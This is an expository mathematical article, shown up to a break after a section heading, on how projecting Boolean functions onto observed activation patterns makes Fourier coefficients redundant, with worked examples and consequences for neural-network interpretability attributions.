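# Redundant Fourier coefficients in projected Boolean functions, and what they do to attributions

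## Boolean functions, Fourier coefficients and projection onto observed inputs

Fourier analysis of Boolean functions rewrites a function of two-valued inputs as a weighted sum of products of those inputs. Each weight, called a Fourier coefficient, belongs to one group of inputs, so researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks use the weights to identify which inputs or neurons, or groups of them, a model's output depends on. The method is exact when the output is known for every combination of inputs. A trained network's data contains only a small fraction of those combinations. One workaround is to set the function to zero on the rest, but several coefficients can then carry the same information.

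The question has to cover groups of neurons because networks do not reliably give each feature its own neuron. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, point to neurons that respond both to cats and to the fronts of cars. They compare a distributed representation to the ASCII code, in which eight bits together stand for a letter and no single bit has to mean anything. If any set of neurons might represent a feature, a layer of n neurons has 2^n candidate sets, or 1,048,576 for twenty neurons.

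### Parities and the Fourier expansion

A pseudo-Boolean function takes n inputs, each +1 or -1, and returns a real number. Some models have this form from the start. *TetrisCNN for interpretable detection of phases of matter* (2026) trains networks on snapshots of quantum spins, each recorded as +1 or -1, and expands the functions they compute in the way described below. Other models take this form only when probed in a certain way. *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions* (Jin, Xue and colleagues, 2025) holds one input to a classifier fixed and masks some of its features. The mask is a string of keep-or-drop bits, written as 0 and 1, so the classifier's output is a function of bits even if the original features were continuous. The choice of coding has little effect, because swapping the two labels of every bit only changes the sign of the coefficients for groups with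 an odd number of bits.

The building blocks are parities. For a subset S of the inputs, the parity χ_S(x) is the product of the inputs in S. It equals +1 when an even number of them are -1 and -1 when an odd number are, so it computes the exclusive-or of the chosen bits. The parity of the empty set is the constant 1. The standard textbook, by O'Donnell, in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, opens with the theorem that every pseudo-Boolean function has exactly one expression of the form

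f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x),

where the sum runs over all 2^n subsets. The number f̂(S) is the Fourier coefficient of f on S, and the full list of coefficients is the spectrum.

Such an expression always exists. For any input a, the product of the factors (1 + a_i x_i)/2 equals 1 at a and 0 at every other input. Multiplying this product by f(a) and summing over all a gives a function that equals f everywhere. Expanding the brackets leaves only products of distinct variables x_i.

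Finding the coefficients takes one more property. The product of two parities χ_S and χ_T is again a parity, that of the inputs belonging to exactly one of the two sets, because any shared input appears squared. And the average of a non-empty parity over all 2^n inputs is zero: pair each input with the one that differs from it only in a single chosen member of the set, and the two values cancel. So the average of χ_S times χ_T is 1 when S and T are the same set and 0 otherwise. Mathematicians call such a family orthonormal. Multiply both sides of the expansion by χ_S, average over all inputs, and every term but one vanishes:

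f̂(S) = 2^-n Σ_x f(x) χ_S(x).

Because of this formula, a coefficient can be read as a correlation between f and the parity χ_S. If f takes only the values +1 and -1, the product f(x)χ_S(x) is +1 where the function and the parity agree and -1 where they differ. The coefficient is then the fraction of inputs on which they agree minus the fraction on which they disagree. Bun (2022) calls the average product "correlation or average agreement" in the lecture notes *Basics of Boolean Fourier Analysis*. For real-valued functions, the coefficient also depends on the size of f's outputs, and Reing and colleagues describe it as a scaled cosine of the angle between the list of f's 2^n outputs and the list of the parity's 2^n values.

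By orthonormality, the sum of all squared coefficients also equals the average of f(x)² over all inputs (Parseval's identity). For a function with outputs of +1 and -1 this total is 1, so each squared coefficient is its group's share of the total. These shares do not always match everyday ideas of which inputs "work together". In Jin and colleagues' expansion of the logical AND of two bits, for example, the coefficients on the empty set, on each bit alone and on the pair all have size 1/4.

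The expansion is unique because its 2^n unknown coefficients satisfy 2^n linear equations, one for each input, and the matrix of those equations has an inverse. This requires a known output for every input. Interpreting each coefficient as an average agreement also requires all 2^n inputs to count equally in the average. Under unequal weights, the non-empty parities no longer all average to zero, so the average of f times χ_S mixes the coefficients of several groups.

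Waldorp, Marsman and Borsboom (2020), in *Reliability of decisions based on tests*, apply the expansion to pass-or-fail decisions on test items and call the assumption of evenly balanced items unrealistic. If the inputs are biased but independent, a modified set of basis functions restores orthonormality. *Harmonic Analysis of Boolean Networks* (2011) credits this basis to Bahadur. Dependent inputs, such as neurons in a layer, are harder to handle.

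### Majority of three, by hand

The majority function on three variables returns whichever value occurs at least twice. It has only eight possible inputs, so we can compute its coefficients in a table. Each of the last three columns multiplies the output f by a parity, and the bottom row gives the averages. In the table, + means +1 and - means -1.

| x1 | x2 | x3 | f | f·x1 | f·x1x2 | f·x1x2x3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
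| + | + | + | + | + | + | + |
| + | + | − | + | + | + | − |
| + | − | + | + | + | − | − |
| − | + | + | + | − | − | − |
| + | − | − | − | − | + | − |
| − | + | − | − | + | + | − |
| − | − | + | − | + | − | − |
| − | − | − | − | + | − | + |
| | | average | 0 | 1/2 | 0 | -1/2 |

The output agrees with x1 on six inputs and disagrees on two, which gives 6/8 - 2/8 = 1/2. The three inputs play identical roles, so x2 and x3 also get 1/2 and every pair gets 0. The expansion is

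f(x) = (x1 + x2 + x3 - x1x2x3)/2.

The triple term corrects the sum of the single-input terms. When all three inputs are +1, the single-input terms add up to 3/2 and the triple term brings the total down to 1. When two inputs are +1 and one is -1, the single-input terms add up to 1/2 and the triple term raises the total to 1. The four coefficients each have size 1/2, so their squares sum to 1, as Parseval's identity requires.

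Such a table is too large to fill in for a hundred inputs, but we can estimate one chosen coefficient without it by averaging the product of output and parity over random inputs. The number of draws needed depends on the desired accuracy and confidence and hardly at all on n. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, about 4,240 draws put the estimate for a function with ±1 outputs within 0.05 of the truth with 99% confidence. Searching through 2^n groups for the large coefficients is harder, but the Goldreich-Levin algorithm, which Reing and colleagues adapt in their method Activation Spectroscopy, does it efficiently. Both procedures rely on outputs at uniformly random inputs, which are of doubtful value for the inside of a neural network.

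### Reading a network layer as on or off

To apply this to a hidden layer, we have to turn its neurons into two-valued variables. The natural case is a network with ReLU units, which output zero when their total input is negative and otherwise pass it on unchanged. Yerrapati, Dixit and Shukla (2026), in *Neural Ideals and Neural Codes*, count a neuron as active when the weighted sum of its inputs reaches minus its bias, which is the point where a ReLU switches on. With +1 for on and -1 for off, each example produces a pattern of n signs. The real number paired with that pattern is one output logit (the raw score for a class, before conversion into a probability), which the rest of the network computes from the layer.

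*Neurons in Large Language Models* (Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis, 2023) analysed the OPT family, with up to 66 billion parameters, using only whether each feed-forward neuron was on or off. This approach suits most current models less well. According to *Prox* (2026), the most widely adopted gated unit is SwiGLU, which is used in Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral. Layers of this kind do not produce exact zeros (*Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, 2025), so an analyst must pick a threshold, and a different threshold can give different patterns and hence different coefficients. One exception is Nemotron-H-8B, which uses a squared ReLU; *BitSparse* (2026) measured an average of 92.7% zeros in its feed-forward layers.

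Even with ReLU units, the reading discards how strongly each neuron fires. If two examples produce the same pattern at different strengths, their logits may differ, in which case the function has no single value at that pattern. Reing and colleagues acknowledge that this loss of information could be large. In every experiment they ran, each joint pattern corresponded to a unique vector of continuous activations, but they are unsure how far this generalises.

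*Neural networks behave as hash encoders* (He, Lei and colleagues, 2021) provides some support. It reports that almost every training example had its own pattern in a range of image classifiers, but that most MNIST images (handwritten digits) shared patterns in narrow networks with one hidden layer. For deep networks, the paper's patterns cover all layers together, so two examples are less likely to share one than they would be in a single layer. This makes the finding weaker evidence for the one-layer case.

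### Why most patterns never occur

Yerrapati and colleagues trained an MNIST classifier with hidden layers of 64 and 16 neurons. The 16-neuron layer has 65,536 possible binary patterns, so the 60,000 images in the standard training set cannot produce all of them. The 64-neuron layer has about 1.8 × 10^19 possible patterns, and the training images can produce at most about three in a quadrillion.

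The structure of a network rules out further patterns, however much data there is. The same paper gives the example of a small network that computes exclusive-or, with two input neurons and two hidden neurons, one detecting OR and the other AND. Four neurons allow sixteen patterns, but only four ever occur because the inputs determine both hidden neurons. For example, no input can switch on the AND neuron while the OR neuron stays off.

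Neurons that never change state also shrink the set, each halving the number of patterns that can appear. Voita and colleagues found that in some layers of the 66-billion-parameter OPT model, more than 70% of neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. More recently, *Aurora* (2026) found that many neurons in the early layers of Rnj-1, an open-weight model, contributed almost nothing. Of the neurons it classed as dead, 99.7% were dead on every dataset tested, so they would probably stay dead on a broader choice of text.

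An analyst could force a layer into a pattern that never occurs and record the output. Reing and colleagues argue that such outputs are practically useless for learning how the network behaves under the conditions it was trained for. The analyst would also have to invent a strength for each active neuron, because a pattern of signs does not determine the continuous activations.

### Setting the function to zero elsewhere

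Let D be the observed set, meaning the patterns that occur in the data. Reing and colleagues replace f by a projected function g, which equals f on D and zero everywhere else. Since g has a value at all 2^n inputs, the expansion theorem applies to it, and g has a unique spectrum. In the coefficient formula the terms outside D contribute nothing, which leaves

ĝ(S) = 2^-n Σ_{x in D} f(x) χ_S(x).

Equivalently, ĝ(S) is the average of f times χ_S over the observed patterns, multiplied by |D|/2^n, the fraction of all patterns that are in D. An analyst can therefore estimate it by sampling only observed patterns and rescaling. Reing and colleagues use this to extend the sampling guarantees of the Goldreich-Levin algorithm to projected functions. The factor can be very small, at most about 3 × 10^-15 for the 64-neuron layer above, so a coefficient's size is informative relative to the other coefficients,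 and any threshold for a "large" one must be rescaled too. The formula counts each distinct pattern once, however many examples produced it.

Majority of three shows the effect on a small scale. Suppose the data contain only the two unanimous inputs, (1,1,1) with output 1 and (-1,-1,-1) with output -1. Then ĝ({1}) = (1 + 1)/8 = 1/4, and x2, x3 and the triple x1x2x3 get 1/4 by the same sum. For each pair the two terms cancel. The projected function is

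g(x) = (x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2x3)/4,

which does equal 1 and -1 at the two observed inputs and 0 at the other six. Its squared coefficients sum to 1/4, matching an average of g² of 2/8. But the coefficient of the triple has gone from -1/2 to +1/4. The underlying function has not changed at all; the six missing inputs were where the output and the triple parity disagreed.

Infinitely many functions agree with f on D, and the projection picks the one that is zero on every unobserved input. Reing and colleagues defend this choice because unobserved patterns then add nothing to any coefficient, and they liken it to a maximum-entropy condition, a rule that assumes as little as possible beyond the known constraints. Zero seems reasonable as a convention, but it is not a neutral value for every output. For example, adding 1 to the majority function changes only the constant term on the full cube. But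 when only the two unanimous inputs are observed, their outputs become 2 and 0, and all eight coefficients of the projected function equal 1/4, including those of the pairs, which were zero before the shift. Logits are exposed to this problem because adding the same constant to the logits of all classes leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.

### Other operations called projection

The word "projection" has several established meanings in this area, and they give different results. *On the Probabilistic Degree of an n-variate Boolean Function* (2021) uses "projection" for identifying variables with one another and "restriction" for fixing some of them at chosen values. O'Donnell (2021) uses "restriction" in the same way and shows that each coefficient of the restricted function is a signed sum of coefficients of the original. In *Junta correlation is testable* (2019), the algorithm Coordinate-projection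 averages a function over the variables outside a chosen set. A fourth operation, low-degree truncation, keeps only the terms with at most a given number of variables, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes in its chapter on the hypercube. The four operations compare as follows when applied to majority of three.

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Fix x3 at 1 | (1 + x1 + x2 - x1x2)/2 |
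| Identify x2 with x1 | x1 |
| Average over x3 | (x1 + x2)/2 |
| Keep groups of at most one input | (x1 + x2 + x3)/2 |
| Set to zero except at the two unanimous inputs | (x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2x3)/4 |

Averaging and truncation remove some Fourier coefficients and leave the rest unchanged. Projection onto observed inputs removes entries from the function's table of outputs, which can change every coefficient. From here on, "projection" means only projection onto observed inputs.

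### The four-point example

Reing and colleagues illustrate the consequences with a function of five variables and four observed inputs. The signs again stand for +1 and -1.

| X1 | X2 | X3 | X4 | X5 | f |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| + | + | + | + | + | + |
| + | − | − | − | + | − |
| − | + | − | − | + | − |
| − | − | + | + | + | + |

Five variables allow 32 inputs, so 28 are missing, and the projected function g is zero on all of them. The structure resembles the exclusive-or network: X1 and X2 run through all four of their combinations, and together they determine X3 and X4. X5 never changes, like a neuron that is always on. In every row, the output equals X3, X4 and the product X1X2. A model that computed any one of these three would produce this table, and only an input outside the table could distinguish them. At (1,1,-1,1,1), for example, X3 is -1 while X4 and X1X2 are both 1.

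## Why different coefficients carry the same information

In the four-point example, X3, X4 and the product X1X2 each match the output in every observed row, so they have the same coefficient in the projected function, 4/32 = 1/8. Five more products of variables also match the output but are harder to spot in the table.

### The full spectrum of the four-point example

The quickest way to find them is to look first for parities that are constant on the observed set. X5 equals 1 in every row. X3 and X4 always match, so their product is always 1. X3 also always equals X1X2, so X1X2X3 and X1X2X4 are always 1 too. Multiplying any of these parities by X5 leaves it unchanged, so there are eight constant parities: ∅, {3,4}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, and each of these with 5 added.

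Multiplying a parity by one of these constants does not change its values on the observed inputs. For example, X3 times the constant X1X2X4 is X1X2X3X4, which equals X3 on all four observed inputs. The 32 parities therefore fall into four blocks of eight, and the parities in each block are identical on the observed inputs.

| Values in the four rows | Groups in the block (each also with 5 added) | Coefficient of g |
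|---|---|---|
| + + + + | ∅, {3,4}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4} | 0 |
| + − − + | {3}, {4}, {1,2}, {1,2,3,4} | 1/8 |
| + + − − | {1}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {1,3,4} | 0 |
| + − + − | {2}, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3,4} | 0 |

The output itself has the values + − − +. Parities in the other three blocks agree with it in two rows and disagree in two, so their coefficients vanish. The spectrum has eight coefficients of 1/8 and 24 zeros. The squares add up to 8/64 = 1/8, which matches the average of g², 4/32. Collecting the terms gives

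g(x) = (1 + x5)(x3 + x4 + x1x2 + x1x2x3x4)/8.

At an observed input, the first bracket is 2 and the second is four times the output, so g equals f. At (1,1,-1,1,1), where X3 differs from both X4 and X1X2, the terms in the second bracket cancel, so g is 0.

Reing and colleagues point out that the coefficient of all five variables together is as large as any other, even though X3 alone predicts the output. A reader of the spectrum could mistake it for evidence of a complex five-way relationship. They make a small error in explaining this by equating X3 with X1X2X4X5 on the observed inputs. That product belongs to the constant block and equals 1 in every row. X3 actually equals X1X2X3X4X5, so their argument still holds.

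Filtering by size cannot repair this spectrum, because a cut-off below 1/8 keeps all eight groups and a cut-off above 1/8 keeps none. Changing the four outputs would not change the blocks, which depend only on which inputs occur. The 32 coefficients would still take at most four different values, one for each block.

### How projection mixes the coefficients

The same calculation works for any observed set D. Let I_D be the indicator function of D, equal to 1 on the observed inputs and 0 elsewhere. Projecting f means multiplying it by this indicator, so g = f · I_D. Both factors have Fourier expansions. The product of χ_T and χ_U is the parity of the symmetric difference T△U, the set of variables in exactly one of T and U. In the product of the two expansions, a term χ_T from f and a term χ_U from the indicator combine into χ_S exactly when U = S△T. Collecting all such terms gives

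ĝ(S) = Σ_T f̂(T) Î_D(S△T).

This operation is a convolution. If every input occurs in the data, the indicator is the constant 1. Its only non-zero coefficient then belongs to the empty set, so ĝ(S) equals f̂(S). If any input is missing, the indicator has other non-zero coefficients, and each true coefficient f̂(T) also contributes to the coefficients of other groups.

The amount of leakage has a direct meaning. Write b(U) for the average of χ_U over the observed inputs. By the coefficient formula, Î_D(U) is b(U) multiplied by |D|/2^n, the fraction of inputs that occur. The correlation of two parities on D is the average of their product, and their product is χ_{S△T}, so the correlation is b(S△T). Therefore

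ĝ(S) = (|D|/2^n) Σ_T b(S△T) f̂(T).

Each true coefficient contributes to ĝ(S) in proportion to the correlation between its parity and χ_S on the data D, so it contributes nothing when the two parities are uncorrelated.

The correlation depends only on where the two groups differ, so one matching pair of variables makes many pairs of groups redundant. In the four-point example, X3 and X4 always match, so {1,3} and {1,4} are redundant, as are {3,5} and {4,5}, and ∅ and {3,4}. Every group has a partner that differs from it in exactly variables 3 and 4, which gives 16 redundant pairs. With n variables, there are 2^(n-1) such pairs.

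### When redundancy is all or nothing

Every correlation in the four-point example is either 0 or 1. Relabelling +1 as 0 and -1 as 1 makes the reason easier to see, because it turns multiplication of signs into addition modulo 2 (so 1 + 1 = 0). The four observed inputs become 00000, 01110, 10110 and 11000. Adding any two of them, digit by digit, gives a member of the set. A set that has this property and contains the all-zero string is a linear subspace over the two-element field. It has 2^k members, where k is its dimension, which is 2 here.

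The groups whose parities equal 1 on all of D also form a subspace. *Searching for Regularity in Bounded Functions* (2022) calls it the orthogonal subspace and defines it as the set of strings whose inner product with every member of D is zero. If D has dimension k, then k independent members of D each impose one equation on the n digits of such a string, which leaves 2^(n-k) strings. With five variables and dimension 2, there are eight, which matches the number of constant parities found above.

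Any other parity averages to zero on D. Suppose χ_U equals -1 at some observed input a. Adding a to every member of D only reorders D, but it reverses the sign of χ_U at each member. The average of χ_U must then equal its own negative, so it is zero.

When every correlation is zero or one, the convolution formula makes the projected coefficient ĝ(S) the average of the true coefficients over the block of 2^(n-k) groups containing S. If the underlying function is X3, the block containing {3} has one true coefficient of 1 and seven zeros, so all eight projected coefficients are 1/8. The functions X4 and X1X2 each give the same average. The formula also explains why the triple's coefficient changed sign for the majority function when only its two unanimous inputs occur. The three single variables and the triple then form one block with true coefficients 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 and -1/2, so the projected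 coefficient of each is the average, 1/4.

So the data determine only the sum of the coefficients in each block, not how that sum is divided among them. In the four-point example, the coefficients of any function that fits the table add up to 1 over the block of {3} and to 0 over each of the other three blocks. A model might put the whole 1 on X3, split it between X3 and X4, or use larger coefficients that partly cancel.

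If X5 were always -1 instead of always 1, the observed inputs would form a shifted copy of a subspace, called an affine subspace. The blocks would remain, but the coefficients in a block would be equal only up to sign. For example, the coefficient of {3} would still be 1/8, but that of {3,5} would be -1/8. Either way, a variable that never changes doubles the size of every block. If 20 neurons in a layer never change state, each coefficient appears, up to sign, at least 2^20 = 1,048,576 times.

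Affine subspaces are the only observed sets on which any two parities are either uncorrelated or identical up to sign. This follows from a classical theorem of Rothschild and van Lint, which *A Generalization of a Theorem of Rothschild and van Lint* (Xie, Xu and Xu, 2021) takes as its starting point. By this theorem, a function with values 0 and 1 is the indicator of an affine subspace if all its non-zero Fourier coefficients have the same absolute value, 1/2^k for some k.

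### Aliasing in designed experiments

Statisticians call this effect confounding or aliasing, and they knew about it long before anyone applied it to neural networks. It arises in fractional factorial designs, which are experiments that save effort by running only some combinations of factor settings. NIST's *Confounding (also called aliasing)* describes a design that sets the third factor, X3, to the product of X1 and X2 in every run, so the experimenter cannot estimate the effect of X3 separately from the interaction of X1 and X2. The same relation holds in the four-point example.

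*Fractional Factorial Designs* (Rocke, 2025) describes an experiment with four factors that might affect the stability of a chemical product: acid concentration (A), catalyst concentration (B), temperature (C) and monomer concentration (D). A full experiment needs 16 runs. This one used eight, with the fourth factor set to the product of the other three, so that ABCD is always 1. The six two-way interactions then fall into three pairs whose members can't be told apart: AB and CD, AC and BD, and AD and BC. The design doesn't mix the four single-factor effects with any of these interactions.

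An experimenter chooses the runs and so knows in advance which effects will merge. An analyst of a trained network has to discover the merged groups afterwards, because the observed set comes from the data and the weights. The effects in a network may also merge only partially.

### Partial redundancy

Removing two runs from Rocke's design, the one with all four factors high and the one with all four low, breaks the clean pattern. The six remaining runs are the four-bit strings with two +1s and two -1s, which we call the balanced strings. In this example, the output is x1x2.

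With all eight runs, the projected function has coefficient 8/16 = 1/2 at {1,2} and at {3,4}, and zero everywhere else. In the two strings taken away, x1x2 is 1 and so is the parity of every group with an even number of variables. Removing them subtracts 2/16 = 1/8 from the coefficient of each even-sized group. For odd-sized groups the two removed terms cancel. The result is:

| Groups | Coefficient |
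|---|---|
| {1,2}, {3,4} | 3/8 |
| ∅, {1,3}, {1,4}, {2,3}, {2,4}, {1,2,3,4} | -1/8 |
| The eight groups of odd size | 0 |

On the full set of 16 inputs, x1x2 has a single non-zero coefficient, equal to 1. After projection it has eight, two large and six small. The two large ones, for {1,2} and {3,4}, are duplicates because x1x2 and x3x4 agree on every balanced string. The six small ones come from partial redundancy. Any two bits of a balanced string are equal in two of the six strings and unequal in four, a correlation of -1/3. Since {1,2} and {1,3} differ only in variables 2 and 3, {1,3} receives -1/3 of the true coefficient times 6/16, which is -1/8, even though the output does not depend on x1x3. Here, a size cut-off between 1/8 and 3/8 removes the six spurious terms, but it cannot separate {1,2} from {3,4} because their coefficients are equal.

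In *Learning complexity of many-body quantum sign structures*, Schurov, Kravchenko and colleagues (2025) found the same effect in physics, where balanced strings occur naturally. They study the pattern of plus and minus signs in the lowest-energy states of quantum magnets. For the simplest magnets, the Marshall-Peierls rule gives each sign as the product of the spins on one of two interleaved sublattices, which is a single parity. But only configurations with the smallest possible total spin have non-zero weight in these states, and these configurations are balanced when the number of spins is even. When they set the rule to zero on all other configurations, its expansion gained more terms, though they note that all but two of the coefficients are very small.

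In a balanced configuration of 24 spins, the largest system in the study, twelve spins are -1, so the product of all 24 is 1. The product over one sublattice therefore equals the product over the other, and both have a Fourier coefficient equal to the fraction of configurations that are balanced, 2,704,156 out of 16,777,216, or about 0.16. The product over a group that differs from a sublattice in two spins has a correlation of -1/23 with the sublattice's product, and a coefficient of about -0.007. The small terms are so numerous that together they hold about 68% of the sum of squared coefficients. But one parity reproduces every sign correctly on the balanced configurations, so a long list of non-zero coefficients is poor evidence that the underlying rule is complicated.

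Partial redundancy also appears in the exclusive-or network of Yerrapati and colleagues, which has two input neurons (x1 and x2), an OR neuron (x3) and an AND neuron (x4). Its four patterns, with + for on, are ++++, +−+−, −++− and −−−−. The product of all four neurons is 1 in each pattern, so x1x2 and x3x4 are exact duplicates. The OR neuron agrees with x1 in three of the four patterns, so their correlation is 1/2. Projecting the function x1x2 onto these patterns gives coefficients of 1/4 at {1,2} and {3,4}, and coefficients of size 1/8 at eight other groups, including each hidden neuron on its own. Xie and colleagues extended the classical theorem to cases like this, where the indicator's non-zero coefficients have two sizes, one double the other. Roughly, the observed set must then consist of two or four separate affine subspaces. The exclusive-or patterns form two such subspaces, with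 two patterns in each.

### Measuring the overlap

The Gram matrix is the standard summary of these correlations. Its entry for S and T is the average of χ_S times χ_T over the observed inputs, which equals b(S△T). The diagonal entries are all 1, and if every input occurs, the other entries are 0. Every row contains the same 2^n numbers in a different order. In the four-point example, each row has eight 1s and 24 zeros. For the balanced strings, each row has two 1s, six entries of -1/3 and eight zeros. Multiplying the list of true coefficients by the Gram matrix, and then by |D|/2^n, gives the list of projected coefficients. This is the convolution formula in matrix form.

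Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, plot such matrices for ten binary variables, using parities rescaled to suit the data. When the variables are independent, only the diagonal is non-zero. As the variables become more correlated, more off-diagonal entries become non-zero. The paper gives two common reasons why most inputs never occur: small samples, and one-hot encoding, which replaces a category with a row of bits, exactly one of which is on. One-hot encoding alone produces heavy overlap. If a category has ten options, and so ten observed patterns, any two of the ten bits differ in two patterns and agree in eight, so their correlation is 0.6. Each bit is off in nine of the ten patterns, so its correlation with the constant parity is -0.8.

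How large a correlation must be to matter depends on the use. Reing and colleagues call two parities redundant when their inner product on the observed inputs is not zero. Taken literally, this definition makes almost every pair redundant. An average of an odd number of signs cannot be zero, so every pair is redundant on an observed set of odd size. For 1,000 random inputs, a given pair has a correlation of exactly zero only about 2.5% of the time. Any practical test therefore needs a threshold, and their algorithm uses one.

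A simple bound helps to choose it. Suppose the output is always +1 or -1 and two parities have correlation r on D. The parities disagree on a fraction (1 - r)/2 of the observed inputs, and on each of these the product of output and parity differs by 2. The averages of the two products over D therefore differ by at most 1 - r. At r = 0.9 they are within 0.1 of each other for any such function. At r = 1/3 they can differ by as much as 2/3, so the bound constrains them very little. The two coefficients must be identical only at r = 1, and opposite only at r = -1.

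The most cautious single number to report is the largest absolute value off the diagonal, which equals the largest |b(U)| over all non-empty groups U. One row of the table contains every value, so there is no need to build all 2^n rows, which would be infeasible for large n.

Averages over the whole table reveal little about the structure of the data. Parseval's identity, applied to the indicator of D, shows that the squares of b(U) over all 2^n groups add up to 2^n/|D|, so their mean is 1/|D| for every observed set of that size. In the four-point example, eight of the 32 squares are 1 and the rest are 0, which gives a mean of 1/4. An observed set of the same size with fewer exact duplicates has the same total, but more of it is spread over weak correlations.

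### Small-bias sets

Computer scientists have studied sets that spread the total as evenly as possible, for a different purpose. Many algorithms use random bits, which take resources to produce. In *Small-bias probability spaces*, Naor and Naor looked for small collections of strings that could stand in for all 2^n of them. For each non-empty group, take the probability that its parity is even minus the probability that it is odd. The collection is ε-biased if the size of this difference, called the bias, is at most ε for every group.

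The bias of a group U is the absolute value of b(U), and every off-diagonal entry of the Gram matrix is b(U) for some non-empty U. An observed set is therefore ε-biased exactly when no two parities have a correlation larger than ε on it. Results on small-bias sets thus show how much data is needed to keep all overlap small. Moore and Russell (2012), in *Optimal ε-biased sets with just a little randomness*, recall that a random set works if its size is on the order of n/ε². Known lower bounds come close to this, at least when ε is not extremely small, so no choice of inputs can do much better than a random one.

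Naor and Naor also show that if every bias is at most ε, the joint distribution of any k variables is within 2^(k/2) · ε of uniform. The distance here is the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all 2^k outcomes. With ε = 0.03 and four variables, it is at most 0.12.

### How much overlap to expect from random inputs

Random inputs are the favourable case, and they show how much redundancy comes from having little data, before any structure in the network adds to it. The same case arises when an analyst estimates coefficients by random sampling. Schurov and colleagues point out that if one estimates every coefficient from the same sample and keeps them all, the resulting function matches the sample up to a constant factor and is zero on every other input. The estimates are therefore the spectrum of the function projected onto the sample, multiplied by a constant, and the sampling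 error in each coefficient is leakage from other coefficients.

With 100 variables and 1,000 random inputs, the correlation between any given pair of parities is an average of 1,000 random signs, so its typical size is 1/√1000, or about 0.03. This size does not depend on the number of variables.

The largest correlation in the table depends on the number of variables. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that a given parity has an average larger than ε in absolute value is at most 2exp(-500ε²). There are about 2^100 parities, and the sum of their chances (the union bound) falls below 1 only once ε reaches about 0.37. Moore and Russell's calculation for a related random construction requires slightly more than 2 ln 2 · n/ε² strings, which also gives an ε of about 0.37 for n = 100 and 1,000 strings. The bound is fairly tight, because nearly 90 parities are expected to exceed 0.35, so at least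 some almost certainly will.

Most of these parities involve around 50 variables, and few analysts would consider such groups. Naor and Naor also cover a restricted version of the criterion, in which only groups up to a given size need low bias. Comparing groups of at most two variables requires low bias for groups of up to four, because two disjoint pairs differ in four variables. With 100 variables, there are 4,087,976 groups of that size or smaller, counting the empty set. The same union bound then gives about 0.18 for 1,000 inputs, which is half the figure for all groups but still six times the typical correlation.

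With 50 inputs, exact duplicates are certain, because there are 2^100 parities but only 2^50 possible lists of values on those inputs. Naor and Naor use rank to make the general point that fewer than n strings cannot distinguish all the groups of n variables. At least 2^50 parities equal 1 on all 50 inputs, so every parity has more than 10^15 exact duplicates. Among parities of at most two variables each, some pair will probably also be strongly correlated, agreeing or disagreeing on at least 42 of the 50 inputs (a correlation of at least 0.68 in absolute value).

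Reing and colleagues used these sizes in a synthetic test, which added 96 variables of random noise to four meaningful ones and drew either 1,000 or 50 samples for each estimate. Based on the figures above, the groups are much harder to tell apart with 50 samples, even before the network introduces any dependence between variables.

Parities can also be redundant when no two are strongly correlated. Restricted to D, each parity is a list of |D| numbers, so at most |D| parities can be linearly independent. In any larger set, at least one parity is a weighted sum of the others. *Resolvable Fourier Degree and Minimax Estimation on the Boolean Hypercube* (Biau, 2026) uses this limit to define resolution as the largest group size for which the number of parities up to that size is at most the number of inputs. With a million random inputs and 100 variables, the resolution is three, since there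 are 166,751 groups of up to three variables. With 1,000 variables, it is only two, because groups of three would add more than 166 million coefficients.

The 1,000 inputs in the test above are enough to resolve single variables but not the 4,950 pairs, and the 50 inputs are too few even for single variables. Biau proves that this degree determines the best possible worst-case error, up to constant factors, when the only other assumption is a limit on how strongly the function reacts to changes in single inputs. If a function is known to involve only a few variables, much less data may be enough. The count limits the recovery of all groups up to a given size at once, but not the search for one strong group among them.

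### Why network data overlap more

Activation patterns are not random strings, so the figures for random inputs are a poor guide to the largest overlaps in a network. *Information Theoretically Secure Databases* (2016) proves that on any set covering a large part of the hypercube, even one chosen by an adversary, relatively few groups of a given size can have a significant bias. But the observed patterns of a wide layer cover a vanishing fraction of the hypercube, and the guarantee is weak for such small sets. For example, 1,024 patterns on 100 neurons might consist of every combination of ten neurons, with the other 90 constant. Each parity then has 2^90 - 1 duplicates up to sign, whereas 1,024 random patterns would probably produce none.

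Structure in the inputs also changes which groups coincide. With 50 random inputs on 100 variables, the smallest group that exactly duplicates a given single variable usually has about a dozen members, so an analyst who prefers small groups would rarely be misled by it. In the four-point example, the single variables X3 and X4 duplicate each other, so preferring small groups doesn't help in choosing between them.

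## Redundancy compared with interaction, synergy and back-up

A spectrum with many equal coefficients is not necessarily redundant. Take the function of three bits that equals 1 when all three are +1 and 0 otherwise, and suppose we know its value on all eight inputs. Its expansion comes from multiplying out (1 + x1)(1 + x2)(1 + x3)/8:

f(x) = (1 + x1 + x2 + x3 + x1x2 + x1x3 + x2x3 + x1x2x3)/8.

This spectrum has eight coefficients of 1/8, the same number and size as in the four-point example. But here all eight are necessary.

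### Testing whether a coefficient is necessary

If we leave out any one term of the three-bit function, the output is wrong by 1/8 at every input. Changing the other seven weights cannot correct this, because the expansion on the full cube is unique. In the four-point example, by contrast, X3 alone reproduces all four observed outputs if we raise its weight from 1/8 to 1, so we can drop the other seven terms.

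A test for redundancy has to let the remaining weights change. If we delete one of the eight terms in the four-point example and keep the other weights fixed, the outputs on the observed inputs shrink to 7/8 of their true values. Deleting terms one at a time without refitting would therefore make every term seem to matter in both examples. A better test is to count how many of the parities are linearly independent on the observed inputs. If all of them are, no term with a non-zero coefficient can be removed without changing the outputs. If not, at least one term can be removed by refitting the others. The count is eight out of eight for the three-bit function and one out of eight for the four-point example.

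This test requires the set of observed inputs as well as the spectrum. Suppose the data contain only the input (1,1,1), with output 1. The projected function is zero on the other seven inputs, so it is the same three-bit function as before, with the same eight coefficients. But the constant parity alone now reproduces the data, because the seven zeros, which were observed outputs before, are now filler. A projected spectrum is therefore hard to interpret without the observed set.

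### One term or eight

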